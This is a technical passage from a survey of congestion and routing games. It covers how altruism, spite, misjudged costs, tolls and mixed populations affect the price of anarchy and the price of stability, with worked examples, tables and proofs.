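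The ratio is lowest, at 2.155, when ρ = 0.626. ρ has this value when players are fairly spiteful (β = −0.37), when they underestimate the number of other users by 37 per cent, or when they pay a constant toll of about 60 per cent of what a lone user's trip would cost.

Kleer and Schäfer had no matching upper bound for ρ below 0.626, but the same condition yields one. With λ = 1 and μ = (1−ρ/2)², the right side exceeds the left by u² − u + (1 − 3ρ/2)x, where u = y − ρx/2. This difference is never negative when x and y are whole numbers and ρ is at most 0.536, so the ratio is at most 4/(ρ(4−ρ)). This bound has the same formula as the one for optimists among a continuum of drivers, and it grows without limit as ρ approaches zero. For ρ between 0.536 and 0.626, the constants (λ, μ) = (1.866ρ, 1 − 0.866ρ) give an upper bound of 2.155.

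An example by Kleer and Schäfer attains the formula for small ρ. Take ρ = 1/2 and a large number n of players. One road costs each user the number of players on it, and many other roads each cost slightly more than n/2 for a single user. If everyone is on the first road, each player pays n but believes he pays about n/2, so nobody leaves. At the optimum, a quarter of the players use the first road, and the ratio of total costs is 16/7, or about 2.29.

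### How altruists get stuck

Chen and colleagues show that their bound is tight by using the three-player layout of main and side roads from the earlier example with errors of 10 per cent. For full altruists, the main roads take 2 minutes per user and the side roads 1 minute per user. If each player uses his own main road and side road, his trip takes 3 minutes and the total is 9. If each instead uses the main roads of both others and the side road of one of them, his trip takes 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 minutes and the total is 27.

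Selfish players never end up there, because a player's own roads are faster for him whatever the others do. A full altruist also considers the other players' times. Returning to his own roads alone would take him 6 + 2 = 8 minutes, saving him 1. He would slow the two players on his main road by 2 minutes each and the one on his side road by 1 minute. On each of the two main roads he left, the remaining user would save 2 minutes. The others would therefore lose 5 minutes and gain 4, which cancels his own saving, so the total would stay at 27 and he has no reason to move. If a second player also returned, the total would fall to 21, and with all three back it would be 9.

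Altruism does harm here because the roads a player should use are crowded with players who should be elsewhere. The more he cares about slowing them down, the less willing he is to switch to those roads. For the same reason, a little spite or a low estimate of the load improves the guarantee. But if players give the load too little weight, they all crowd onto one road, as in the example with ρ = 1/2.

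The three altruists are indifferent about returning, but this bad equilibrium doesn't depend on that. If the main roads took 1.9 minutes per user, a player who returned alone would raise the total from 25.8 to 25.9, so altruists would strictly prefer to stay. The ratio would still be 2.97.

In nonatomic routing, a continuum of drivers can't get stuck like this. Full altruists stop moving when no small shift of traffic lowers the total cost, and since the total cost is convex, no large shift can lower it either, so the outcome is optimal. With three players, the smallest possible shift is one whole player, and the total falls only when several of them move. In finite games, full altruism therefore guarantees only that no single player can lower the total by moving.

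### The best equilibrium

The optimum of the three-player game is also an equilibrium for full altruists. The price of stability measures this more favourable case as the true social cost of the best equilibrium divided by the lowest possible social cost, again in the worst game of the class.

We can bound it with a potential, a single quantity that falls whenever a player makes a move that benefits him. For selfish players on a road that costs each of its x users x, the potential is 1 + 2 + … + x, the sum of the costs the users would incur if they arrived one after another. When a player switches roads, the potential of the whole network changes by exactly as much as his own cost. The outcome with the lowest potential is therefore an equilibrium.

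For players with altruism β, Chen and colleagues add 1−β times this potential to β times the social cost to get a new potential. On a road with x users, the new potential lies between (1+β)x²/2 and x², so the equilibrium that minimizes it costs at most 2/(1+β) times the optimum. Kleer and Schäfer give the exact worst-case ratio, (1+√3)/(β+√3), for β from −0.46 to 1. At β = 1 the new potential equals the social cost, so the optimum is an equilibrium.

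| β | ρ | Worst equilibrium, finite games | Best equilibrium, finite games | Continuum of drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 2.286 | 2.286 | 2.286 |
| −0.37 | 0.626 | 2.155 | 2.012 | 1.894 |
| 0 | 1 | 2.500 | 1.577 | 1.333 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.800 | 1.224 | 1.067 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

From β = −0.37 upwards, more altruism makes the worst equilibrium worse and the best one better. The players who queue in random order show the same pattern. A player who assumes he comes last on a road with x users expects to wait ax, which is exactly what his presence adds to the total wait, so he unintentionally acts as a full altruist. Compared with risk-neutral players, such pessimists lower the price of stability from 1.447 to 1 and raise the price of anarchy from 5/3 to 2.

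The price of stability can also stay low when the price of anarchy is unbounded, as with affine costs whose constant term may be negative. If all roads share one such cost function, the best equilibrium costs at most twice the optimum.

The relevant column depends on what a planner can do. If he can recommend a route to each player, he can start altruists at the optimum and none of them will want to leave it. If he can't influence where they start, only the price of anarchy gives him a guarantee.

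### Games in which altruism does more harm, none, or good

Altruism does much more harm when sharing a facility lowers each player's cost. In a fair cost-sharing game, the users of a facility split its cost equally. Chen and colleagues prove that if all n players have altruism β, the worst equilibrium can cost n/(1−β) times the optimum, but no more.

Their example has two facilities. Suppose they cost 1 and 20, and there are ten players with β = 1/2. If everyone uses the expensive facility, each pays 2. A player who moved to the cheap one would pay 1 and save 1. The other nine would then have to cover the full 20 instead of 18, a loss of 2, which the player counts at half. The player is therefore indifferent, and the outcome is an equilibrium at 20 times the optimal cost. Selfish players would stay with the expensive facility only if it cost at most 10. As β approaches 1, the ratio grows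 without bound, because a full altruist never leaves a facility that others are still paying for.

The best equilibrium improves here too. Its ratio is at most (1−β)H_n + β, where H_n = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For ten players, the bound is 2.93 without altruism and 1.96 with β = 1/2.

In valid utility games, the guarantee is the same whatever the players' levels of altruism between 0 and 1. Players choose resources, and welfare depends only on which resources at least one player has chosen. An additional resource never lowers welfare, and it adds less when others are already in use. Each player's payoff is at least what their presence adds to welfare, and the payoffs sum to no more than welfare. The optimal welfare is then at most twice that of the worst equilibrium.

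A game with two items, each worth 1, attains this ratio. Player 1 takes either item and always earns 1. Player 2 takes item 1 or nothing, and earns 1 only if he takes item 1 and player 1 takes item 2. If player 1 takes item 1 and player 2 takes nothing, welfare is 1, but it would be 2 if player 1 took item 2 and player 2 took item 1. Neither player can raise welfare or his own payoff by moving alone, so caring about welfare gives them no reason to move.

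Rahn and Schäfer, in *Bounding the Inefficiency of Altruism Through Social Contribution Games*, explain why the bound stays at 2. They consider contribution games, in which each player's payoff is exactly what his presence adds to welfare. The other players' total payoff is then the welfare without him, which he can't influence, so any weight he puts on others, positive or negative, multiplies a quantity that doesn't depend on his choice. They prove that if each player's payoff in the original game is at least his contribution, the smoothness bound of the corresponding contribution game also covers all altruistic versions of the original game. For a valid utility game, the contribution game is also a valid utility game, so its bound is 2.

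The same method is less precise for congestion games. With affine costs, the smoothness bound for the contribution game is 17/3, even though its players choose exactly as full altruists do and the ratio never exceeds 3. The 17/3 bound is exact only when players may care about some people and not others.

Altruism can also lower the worst ratio. If all players have the same options and each picks a single resource, the worst pure equilibrium under affine costs is 4/(3+β) times the optimum. This falls from 4/3 for selfish players to 1 for full altruists. Two players and two roads, with costs x and (2+β)x, attain this ratio. If both take the first road, each is indifferent about leaving and the total cost is 4. If they split up, the total is 3+β. Beyond β = 1 the ratio rises again, to (3+β)/4, because the players separate when they should share the first road.

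Kleer and Schäfer give a more general test for such games. If every equilibrium among fully altruistic players is optimal in every game of a class, then increasing altruism between 0 and 1 never raises the price of anarchy in that class. They apply the test to networks built only by joining roads in series and in parallel, where all players share one origin and destination. Sharing an origin and destination isn't enough in general networks, where the worst ratio is still (5+4β)/(2+β), which increases with β.

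These gains are limited to pure equilibria. Suppose m players each pick one of m identical roads uniformly at random, and each player's cost is the number of players on his road. Since the others choose at random, every player is indifferent between the roads, however altruistic he is, so this is a mixed equilibrium. The expected total cost is 2m−1 and the optimum is m. With ten players the ratio is 1.9, even if all of them are fully altruistic.

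### Choosing the distortion

If the distortion is a toll or an assigned objective, a designer can look for the one that minimizes the worst ratio. Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games*, do this for tolls that don't count towards the social cost. They concentrate on local tolls, which depend only on the road's own cost function, whereas a global toll may depend on the whole network and on every player's options. The authority can keep local tolls unchanged when roads open or close and when drivers change their destinations.

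The optimal local toll comes from the linear program that chooses perceived costs. These are the resulting prices of anarchy for polynomial costs:

| Highest degree | No toll | Best local toll | Best constant local toll | Known global toll | Marginal-cost toll |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 2.012 | 2.15 | 2 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 9.58 | 5.101 | 5.33 | 5 | 13.00 |
| 3 | 41.54 | 15.551 | 18.36 | 15 | 57.36 |
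| 4 | 267.64 | 55.452 | 89.41 | 52 | 391.00 |

For affine costs, local tolls lower the worst ratio from 2.5 to 2.012. No local toll can do better, even when players choose among identical machines whose cost is their number of users. A local rule puts the same toll on every machine, and Paccagnan and colleagues show that an equilibrium with a ratio of 2.012 still exists.

A designer gains little from knowing the whole network. Paccagnan and Gairing (2021) prove in *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation* that the global tolls in the table are optimal among those that can be computed efficiently. A local toll on affine roads therefore comes within 1 per cent of this optimum.

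The marginal-cost toll is worse than no toll at every degree. On affine roads it makes selfish players act as full altruists, so its ratio is 3, as in the three-player game. On a road whose cost equals its number of users, each user pays a toll of 0, 1, 2 or 3 when there are one, two, three or four users. One version of the optimal toll, computed from the formula of Paccagnan and colleagues, is 1.01, 1.02, 1.06 and 1.19 for the same loads. This toll hardly rises at low loads, so it makes players less sensitive to one another, as a constant toll does.

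This is consistent with the success of marginal-cost tolls with a continuum of drivers. In a fixed network, these tolls become optimal as the number of players grows, according to earlier work that Paccagnan and colleagues cite. The worst cases in the table add roads along with players, so each player still has a noticeable effect on congestion on the roads he uses.

Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2021), in *The Unintended Consequences of Minimizing the Price of Anarchy in Congestion Games*, prove that under the local toll that minimizes the price of anarchy, the price of stability equals the price of anarchy for all convex costs that never fall with load. With affine costs, this toll raises the price of stability from 1.577 to 2.012. A planner who could have guided untolled players to a good equilibrium may therefore do worse by introducing it. The marginal-cost toll is the only local toll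 with a price of stability of 1, but its price of anarchy is 3.

Chandan and colleagues show that, for affine and for quadratic costs, some local toll improves both the best and the worst equilibrium compared with no toll. A planner's optimal toll depends on how much weight he puts on each equilibrium, but for these costs it is never zero.

Designers of robots or sensors have more freedom, because they can assign each agent's objective directly. *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games* (Singh and Brown, 2026) extends the linear program to agents that can observe only some of the others. Its guarantees are fractions of the optimal welfare, so higher is better, and they cover pure equilibria where these exist.

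In the target-covering problem, the guarantee of 63 per cent depends on full information. Singh and Brown prove that if even one agent cannot observe one other, no choice of objectives guarantees more than 50 per cent. Under the marginal-contribution objective, an agent values a target only if it sees nobody else there, as a full altruist would. This objective guarantees 50 per cent whenever at least one agent in each pair can observe the other. In numerical tests, the objectives that are optimal under full information remained nearly optimal after communication failed.

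The answer changes when agents reinforce one another, so that each additional agent on a target adds at least as much as the one before. Singh and Brown prove that it is then optimal for every agent to ignore the others completely, whatever it can observe. Attention to others can lower welfare. Suppose, for example, that two targets have values of 1 and 2, and that two agents on one target produce four times what one would. If both agents are on the first target, welfare is 4 and each contributes 3. An agent that moved alone to the second target would contribute only 2, so agents that pursue their marginal contribution stay where they are. Agents that ignore each other both choose the second target, and welfare is 8.

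## Populations whose members are distorted differently

Selfish drivers and altruistic drivers can each do well on their own but badly when mixed. Suppose three parallel roads lead from s to t. Road A takes 120x minutes when a share x of all drivers uses it, road B always takes 114 minutes, and road C always takes 60. Half the drivers can use only A or B, and the other half only A or C. If everyone is selfish, the first half takes A, the second half takes C, and every trip lasts 60 minutes. The optimal average trip is less than five seconds shorter, and a population of perfect altruists would achieve it.

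Suppose instead that only the first half is altruistic. An altruist on A counts his own 60 minutes plus the 60 minutes of delay he causes others, so he prefers B, which takes 114 minutes. Selfish drivers then move from C to A until A takes 60 minutes again, so they gain nothing. In equilibrium all the altruists are on B, and the average trip lasts 87 minutes.

That is 1.45 times the optimum. With affine costs, the guarantee is 4/3 for selfish drivers and 1 for perfect altruists, so a mixed population can exceed both bounds. *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) compares mixed and all-selfish traffic on series-parallel networks, a class that includes parallel roads. With polynomial costs of degree at most d, a mixed population's total cost can be up to 1 + dm times that of all-selfish traffic, where m is the share of the smaller group.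 For an even split, this factor is 1.5 with affine costs and 3 with degree four. Three parallel roads are always enough to produce the worst case.

The proof for uniform populations does not apply here, because it uses only the load on each road, not which drivers make up that load. In the example, road A carries half the traffic in both the bad equilibrium and the 60-minute arrangement. But moving from the first to the second replaces selfish drivers on road A, who perceive 60 minutes, with altruists, who perceive 120.

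### Serial-parallel width

Meir and Parkes avoid this problem by bounding each type's cost separately, using the shape of the network. A network is series-parallel if it is a single road, or if we can build it by joining smaller series-parallel networks end to end or side by side. Pigou's two roads form a series-parallel network, and so do the two outer routes of the Braess network, but the full Braess network is not series-parallel because of the link from a to b.

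In *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, Hill and Brown (2024) study series-parallel networks with polynomial costs where every driver may use every route. They prove that replacing selfish drivers with perfect altruists never raises the total travel time on these networks, however many altruists there already are. With every route open to them, the altruists in the three-road example would take road C.

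The serial-parallel width k measures how far other networks depart from the pattern. It is the size of the largest set of roads that is both serial and parallel. A set is serial if a single route from s to t uses all of its roads without visiting a junction twice. It is parallel if it is part of a minimal cut, which is a set of roads whose closure separates s from t but would no longer do so if any one of them stayed open.

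In the Braess network, the roads s–a and b–t form a minimal cut, since closing both of them would block every route. Both also lie on the route s–a–b–t. No set of three roads has both properties, so the width is 2. A width of k means roughly that there are k separate routes and one further route that uses a road from each, so a driver on that further route slows the traffic on all k. A network without loops has width 1 exactly when it is series-parallel, according to a companion paper by Meir and Deligkas.

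### The externality theorem

Suppose everyone travels from s to t on a network of width k. By the theorem, whatever the other drivers do, the cost that a type i driver perceives is at most what it would be if everyone were of type i and there were k times as many drivers. If the type is undistorted, the perceived cost is the true cost.

The proof compares the mixed population, which has r units of traffic, with an equilibrium in which kr units, all of type i, use the same roads. It assumes the opposite of the claim and counts how often traffic crosses a cut.

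1. Suppose type i's cost is higher in the mixed population. Every route that the comparison traffic uses then seems more expensive to type i than it does in the comparison, since otherwise type i would switch to it. Costs never fall with load, so each of these routes contains a road that is busier in the mixed population.
2. Closing one such road on every route would stop all the comparison traffic, so these roads contain a cut. All kr comparison drivers cross it. Each road in the cut carries more traffic in the mixed population, so the mixed population crosses it more than kr times in total.
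3. The mixed population has only r drivers, so some of them must use more than k roads of the cut. Those roads are parallel, and they are serial because one route contains them all. This contradicts a width of k.

Only type i has to be in equilibrium for this argument. The other drivers may follow any rule, or none.

Meir and Parkes also state the theorem for drivers with different trips, but the last step requires a common origin and destination. Suppose that some drivers go from s to t through either a or b, that the roads s–a and b–t each cost x, and that the remaining roads, including one from t back to s, are free. For trips from s to t, the network is series-parallel. But if nearly everybody else travels from b to a, their only route is b–t–s–a, which uses both roads with cost x. Each s–t driver then has a cost of almost 1, compared with 1/2 if everyone travelled from s to t.

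With common trips, the theorem's bound is the best possible for any network of width 2 or more. In the Braess network, for example, suppose s–a and b–t each cost x and the other roads are free. If almost all drivers insist on the route s–a–b–t, then s–a and b–t each carry almost all the traffic, and the few remaining drivers pay almost 1. If everyone were like these few, they would split evenly and each pay 1/2, or exactly 1 with twice the traffic.

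On a series-parallel network, k is 1, so drivers of one type are never worse off in a mixed population than they would be if everyone shared their type. If the other drivers crowd onto one road, they leave room on the alternatives.

### A small misled minority

The theorem's limit is the same whether the other drivers make up 1 per cent of the traffic or 99. The effect a small group can actually have depends on how steep the costs are. In the Braess network, let s–a and b–t each have cost (2x)^M, and let all other roads have zero cost. Undistorted drivers split evenly over the outer routes and each incur a cost of 1, which is optimal.

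Suppose that a share ε of the drivers wrongly believes that s–b and a–t are closed. They all take s–a–b–t, while the others go on splitting evenly. Each variable road then carries (1−ε)/2 + ε = (1+ε)/2 of the traffic, and an undistorted driver pays

(1+ε)^M.

The misled drivers pay twice as much, since they use both roads.

If 1 per cent of drivers are misled (ε = 0.01) and M = 4, the exponent transport planners usually assume, the others' cost rises by 4 per cent. If a tenth are misled, it rises by 46 per cent. At M = 700, a misled 1 per cent multiplies the others' cost by about a thousand. No real road behaves like that, but Meir and Parkes use this construction to show that an arbitrarily small minority can do unlimited damage unless the network is series-parallel or the costs are restricted. They leave open how to bound the harm so that it vanishes as the minority shrinks. Any such bound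 must depend on how steep the costs are, because here a misled share of 1/M at least doubles the others' cost.

Drivers who are unaware of a road act as if its cost were infinite. No constants (λ, μ) cover them, and their own losses can be arbitrarily large. If they know only a road that takes 100 minutes, they will take it even when another takes one minute. But on a series-parallel network with a common origin and destination, the informed drivers are no worse off than they would be if everyone were informed. Meir and Parkes note that Acemoglu and colleagues had proved this case earlier.

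The same holds for malicious drivers, who choose routes in order to delay others. Babaioff, Kleinberg and Papadimitriou studied the effect of a negligible number of them and found examples in which they harm the other drivers and, surprisingly, others in which they help. The externality theorem limits the harm. With affine costs and a width of 2, undistorted drivers never incur more than 8/3 of the optimal average cost (the usual 4/3 multiplied by the width), however many malicious drivers there are.

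### Bounding the total by the average distortion

To bound the cost of the whole population, we need to translate the theorem from perceived costs into true ones. For each type i, let (λ_i, μ_i) be its biased-smoothness constants and P_i the ordinary price-of-anarchy bound for a game in which everyone's cost really is ĉ_i. Let (λ₀, μ₀) be the ordinary constants of the true costs. The smoothness theorem of Meir and Parkes limits type i's average true cost to

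[λ₀/(1−√μ₀)²] · P_i · [λ_i/(1−μ_i)]

times the optimal average with k times as many drivers.

The factors come from a chain of comparisons. Biased smoothness implies ĉ_i ≥ (1−μ_i)c, so type i's true cost is at most its perceived cost divided by 1−μ_i. The externality theorem compares that perceived cost with the one in the larger, uniform population, where P_i limits perceived cost to a multiple of the true optimum's perceived cost. Biased smoothness also gives an upper limit on ĉ_i/c, which bounds the optimum's perceived cost in terms of its true cost.

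The result for each type involves only that type's distortion, so adding the results, weighted by each type's share of the traffic, gives a bound that depends on the average distortion. If true and perceived costs are affine, the ratio for the whole population is at most 16k/3 times the average of λ_i/(1−μ_i). On a series-parallel network, the bound does not include the factor k.

The constant makes this guarantee weak in practice. For undistorted drivers on a series-parallel network, the bound is 7.1, while the true value is 4/3. Most of the excess comes from using general limits on ĉ_i/c. An analyst who knows that type i's perceived costs lie between c/B_i and A_ic can use these limits in the chain instead. For affine costs, the bound is then 4k/3 times the average of A_iB_i. If nine tenths of the drivers perceive costs correctly and the rest overestimate some of them by up to a factor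 of five, the average is 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 5 = 1.4, and the bound on a series-parallel network is 1.87.

On wider networks, a type's own distortion and the behaviour of the others can reinforce each other. An example is the Braess network with costs of x on s–a and b–t, plus a direct road from s to t that always costs 5.5. Sixty per cent of drivers believe s–b and a–t are closed and take the link, while the other 40 per cent are pessimists with p = 10. To the pessimists, each variable road seems to cost at least 6, so they take the direct road and pay 5.5. Undistorted drivers in their place would pay 0.8. If everyone were a pessimist, traffic would split evenly over the outer routes and each driver would pay only 0.5, which is optimal. Meir and Parkes generalize this example to show that their bound must include the product of k and λ_i/(1−μ_i), up to a constant factor.

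### Bounding the total by the worst distortion

For polynomial costs there is also a bound that doesn't depend on the network and allows drivers to have different trips. Suppose that all perceived costs are polynomials of degree at most d and that every driver's perceived costs lie between c/B and Ac. The biased price of anarchy is then at most

(d+1)(AB)^(d+1).

Meir and Parkes derive their bound from a theorem of Gairing, Monien and Tiemann, which limits the price of anarchy to (d+1)(AB)^d when players perceive different costs and welfare is the sum of those perceived costs. Converting that sum to true costs multiplies the bound by another factor of AB.

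Here A and B have to cover the most distorted driver, even if no other driver is distorted, so the two approaches are useful in different situations. The table shows both approaches for a population in which everyone errs by up to 10 per cent in either direction, and for the one in which a tenth of the drivers overestimate costs by up to a factor of five. The columns for width 1 and width 2 assume that all drivers have the same origin and destination.

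| Population | Degree of costs | Average distortion, width 1 | Average distortion, width 2 | Worst distortion, any network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All err by up to 10% | 1 | 1.63 | 3.26 | 2.99 |
| A tenth err up to fivefold | 1 | 1.87 | 3.73 | 50 |
| All err by up to 10% | 4 | 2.63 | 42 | 13.6 |
| A tenth err up to fivefold | 4 | 3.01 | 48 | 15,625 |

If everyone makes small errors, the bound based on the worst distortion is already better than the one based on the average at width 2. If a few drivers make large errors, the bound based on the average is better, and with affine costs it remains better up to width 26. On series-parallel networks with common trips, the average always gives the better bound.

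Before using the bound on the worst distortion, an analyst should divide each type's perceived costs by its own constant, chosen to make A and B as small as possible. This rescaling changes nobody's choices. Suppose one group counts every minute as two and the rest perceive costs correctly. With A = 2, the affine bound is 8. Halving that group's perceived costs makes them equal to the true costs and lowers the bound to 2.

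### Unequal altruism in finite games

With finitely many players, generalized smoothness already covers mixed populations, and the difficulty is to find good constants. For affine congestion games in which players' altruism ranges from β_min to β_max, Chen and colleagues prove a bound of

(5 + 2β_max + 2β_min) / (2 − β_max + 2β_min).

If all players have the same altruism level β, the bound reduces to the known (5+4β)/(2+β), which is 2.5 when everyone is selfish (β = 0) and 3 when everyone is perfectly altruistic (β = 1). If the population mixes selfish players and perfect altruists, the bound rises to 7.

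Most of this increase comes from the method of proof. When players try their optimal actions, the proof treats everyone who joins a road as having altruism β_max and everyone who leaves one as having β_min. An altruist also perceives larger changes than a selfish player because he adds the changes in other people's costs to his own, so an unweighted sum over the players gives him too much influence.

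In *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context*, Bilò (2013) rescales perceived costs so that more altruistic players have less influence on the bound. A player with altruism β puts a weight of v = β/(1+β) on the others' costs and 1−v on his own. This leaves his choices unchanged but halves the perceived costs of a perfect altruist. For pure equilibria the bound becomes (5 + 2v_max − 3v_min)/(2 − v_max), which is 4 when perfect altruists are mixed with selfish players. Bilò had no example matching this bound.

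The player weights that Nadav and Roughgarden introduced can lower this to 3. Give every perfect altruist a weight of 1 and every selfish player a weight of 3/2, and let every road cost its number of users, as in the earlier proofs. For an altruist, leaving a road with x users saves 2x − 1 and joining one adds 2x + 1. For a selfish player, the weighted amounts are 3x/2 and 3(x+1)/2. On a road with x users in the equilibrium and y in the optimum, there are three cases:

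- **Two or more users.** At worst, everyone who leaves is selfish and everyone who joins is an altruist. With λ = 3 and μ = 0, the condition is x² − 3x²/2 + (2x+1)y ≤ 3y². This is the same as (x−2y)²/2 + y(y−1) ≥ 0, which holds for all whole numbers.
- **One user.** The condition is at worst 1 − 1 + 3y ≤ 3y², which also holds.
- **No users.** It is at worst 3y/2 ≤ 3y², which holds too.

Giving each player i a weight of 3/(2+β_i) extends the same calculation to every mixture of altruism levels between 0 and 1. The bound is (5+4β_max)/(2+β_max), where β_max is the highest altruism level in the population, so the worst case is no worse than if every player had altruism level β_max.

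| β_min | β_max | Chen and colleagues | Bilò | Weights of 3/(2+β_i) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 4.00 | 3.40 | 2.80 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 4.00 | 3.33 | 3.00 |
| 0 | 1 | 7.00 | 4.00 | 3.00 |

The bound in the last column is exact. The three-player game with main and side roads attains it when all three players have altruism β_max, and we can add less altruistic players on low-cost private roads without noticeably changing the ratio. The bound also holds for coarse correlated equilibria and no-regret play.

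Mixing is more harmful if players care about particular people. Bilò proves that the worst ratio for pure equilibria is exactly 17/3 when each player may assign any weight from 0 to 1 to each of the others. If such concern is not mutual, even a game with three players may have no pure equilibrium. Altruists improve the guarantee in simpler games. Chen and colleagues study games in which all players have the same options and each picks a single resource with an affine cost. If a share q of the players are perfect altruists and the rest are selfish, the ratio for pure equilibria is at most (4−2q)/(3−q). This bound falls from 4/3 with no altruists to 1.2 when half the players are altruists, and to 1 when all of them are.

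### Testing one type at a time

Meir and Parkes analyze a continuum of drivers by checking each type separately. They ask whether a similar analysis is possible for finite games whose players have different distortions. No general answer seems to have been published. The linear program of Chandan and colleagues gives exact bounds when players misjudge load, but only if they all misjudge it in the same way.

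The proof for unequal altruism works one type at a time, which gives a partial answer for affine costs. It multiplies each type's costs by a weight and sets two limits for any road whose cost equals its number of users. Leaving such a road when it has x users must reduce a player's weighted cost by at least 1 if x = 1 and by at least 3x/2 if x is larger. Joining such a road when it has x users must increase his weighted cost by at most 3 if x is 0 or 1 and by at most 2x + 1 otherwise. If some weight makes a type satisfy both limits, the bound of 3 still holds when players of that type join the population, whatever the mixture.

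Players who overestimate the number of others by a factor of up to two pass this test, because they perceive the same costs as altruists. Players who count only half of the others fail it, because they would need a weight of at most 2 to satisfy the limit for joining a road with one user, but a weight close to 3 to satisfy the limit for leaving a very crowded road. They might pass under other limits, but the best limits cannot be determined from the separate bounds for each type, because those bounds do not account for one type taking the space that another gives up, as with the altruists on road B.

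## Separating the harm of the distortion from the harm of selfishness

In the earlier example of two roads misjudged by 10 per cent, everyone spends 44 minutes on a trip that could average 28.6. If the drivers knew the true times, they would need 36 minutes. The biased price of anarchy is therefore a product of two ratios:

44/28.6 = (44/36) × (36/28.6), or 1.54 = 1.22 × 1.26.

The factor 1.26 is the ordinary price of anarchy, which measures the harm of selfishness. The factor 1.22 is the deviation ratio, which measures the harm of the misjudgment. It is the true social cost of the distorted equilibrium divided by that of the undistorted equilibrium. A planner can use it to measure the gain from better information, and the biased price of anarchy to measure the gain from full control over the traffic.

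Nikolova and Stier-Moses introduced this comparison for drivers who dislike variance and called its worst case the price of risk aversion. Kleer and Schäfer extended it to any distortion within given limits and named it the deviation ratio. Brown compared partly altruistic traffic with all-selfish traffic in the same way and called this the perversity index.

### How the two ratios can differ

The undistorted equilibrium never costs less than the optimum, so the deviation ratio is never larger than the biased price of anarchy. Any upper bound on the biased price of anarchy therefore also bounds the deviation ratio, but sometimes very loosely. On two parallel roads with costs 1 and x^d, undistorted drivers all take the variable road, and their price of anarchy grows roughly as d/log d, reaching 18 for d = 100. Yet on parallel roads, if drivers overestimate costs by at most 20 per cent, their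 equilibrium costs at most 20 per cent more than the undistorted one, however steep the cost functions are.

Kleer and Schäfer show that, for affine costs and one-sided errors, the worst biased price of anarchy exceeds the worst deviation ratio by at most 1/3. If drivers may perceive costs as up to twice their true size, the worst biased price of anarchy is 2.29 and the worst deviation ratio is at least 2, so the distortion causes most of the loss.

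The deviation ratio can also fall below 1. The pessimists in the quadratic Braess network have a true cost of 1.25 each, compared with 2 for undistorted drivers, so their deviation ratio is 0.625.

A toll can lower the worst-case biased price of anarchy and still increase congestion on some networks. A marginal-cost toll that drivers feel twice as strongly as intended lowers the worst biased price of anarchy for affine costs from 4/3 to 9/8. But on the pair of roads that attains 9/8, with costs 1 and 4x/9, drivers would reach the optimum without a toll. *Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?* (2019) proves more generally that when tolls are chosen to minimize the price of anarchy for a uniform population, the networks with the worst outcomes under those tolls would have less congestion without them.

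### A bound that grows with the network

Suppose that all drivers travel from s to t through a network with n junctions, and that every road's perceived cost lies between c and (1+δ)c. The costs may have any shape as long as they are continuous and never fall with load. The deviation ratio is then at most

1 + δ⌈(n−1)/2⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Nikolova and Stier-Moses proved this for aversion to variance, with δ = γτ. Kleer and Schäfer extended it to drivers who share an origin but have different destinations. If the smallest group of drivers has size 1 and all the groups together have size r, the bound is

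1 + δ⌈(n−1)/2⌉r.

The proof compares the roads that gained traffic because of the distortion with those that didn't. In the Braess network, for example, the distortion might move drivers onto the link from a to b and away from the roads s–b and a–t.

1. Distorted drivers on the route s–a–b–t see s–a–b as no worse than s–b, and a–b–t as no worse than a–t. Adding these two comparisons counts the link twice. Subtracting it once shows that the perceived cost of their trip is at most ĉ(s–b) + ĉ(a–t) − ĉ(a–b).
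2. The true cost of a trip is no more than its perceived cost, which is the same for all drivers. So every driver's true cost is at most (1+δ)[c(s–b) + c(a–t)] − c(a–b), at the distorted loads.
3. Now replace the distorted loads with the undistorted ones. The roads s–b and a–t carry more traffic there, so their costs are at least as high. The link carries less, so we subtract no more than before. The bound therefore still holds.
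4. Let T be the cost of a trip in the undistorted equilibrium. Drivers on s–b don't prefer s–a–b, so c(s–b) − c(a–b) ≤ c(s–a). Adding c(a–t) to both sides gives c(s–b) + c(a–t) − c(a–b) ≤ T.
5. The distorted trip therefore costs at most T + δ[c(s–b) + c(a–t)]. Each of these two roads lies on a route that costs T, so the total is at most (1+2δ)T.

The proof follows an alternating path from s forward to b, backward along the link to a, and forward again to t. Such a path runs forward along roads that carry at least as much traffic without the distortion as with it, and backward along roads that carry more traffic with it.

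Such a path always exists. If the path could not leave some group of junctions that includes s but not t, every road out of the group would have gained traffic and no road into it would have. The net traffic leaving the group would then have risen, which is impossible because the number of drivers hasn't changed. The path can therefore always reach one more junction, until it arrives at t.

Each forward stretch of the path adds at most δT to the bound. The path visits no junction twice, so it has at most n−1 roads. At least one backward road separates any two forward stretches, so there are at most ⌈(n−1)/2⌉ forward stretches.

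In a series-parallel network, some alternating path uses only forward edges, so the deviation ratio is at most 1+δ whatever the network's size. Kleer and Schäfer's later paper gives exact bounds for mixed populations on these networks. If a tenth of the drivers overestimate some costs by a factor of up to five and the rest see them correctly, the deviation ratio is at most 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.4. Multiplying by 4/3 for selfishness gives the bound of 1.87 found earlier for the same drivers with affine costs.

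### Networks that reach the bound

The earlier Braess network with risk-averse drivers attains 1+2δ, the limit for four junctions. *Asymptotically tight bounds for inefficiency in risk-averse selfish routing* gives examples that attain the limit whenever the number of junctions is a power of two. Kleer and Schäfer use larger versions of the Braess network to attain it for any number of junctions from four up.

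In their network with 100 junctions, undistorted drivers split evenly over 50 routes. Each route has one road that always takes an hour and variable roads that have no delay at this load. Another 49 routes each have their own hour-long road between two variable roads. If drivers overestimate the time on the hour-long roads of the original 50 routes by a share δ, they can all end up on the other 49. The load on each variable road then rises from 1/50 to 1/49 of the traffic, and this small increase adds 50δ hours to every trip. A driver who went back alone to one of the original routes would save δ hours, but he overestimates that route by exactly δ hours and so expects no gain.

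The factor r appears when a small group's change of route delays a much larger group. In Kleer and Schäfer's example, the larger group has a road to itself, with no delay. When a tiny part of the smaller group moves onto this road, everyone there loses as much time as the smaller group does.

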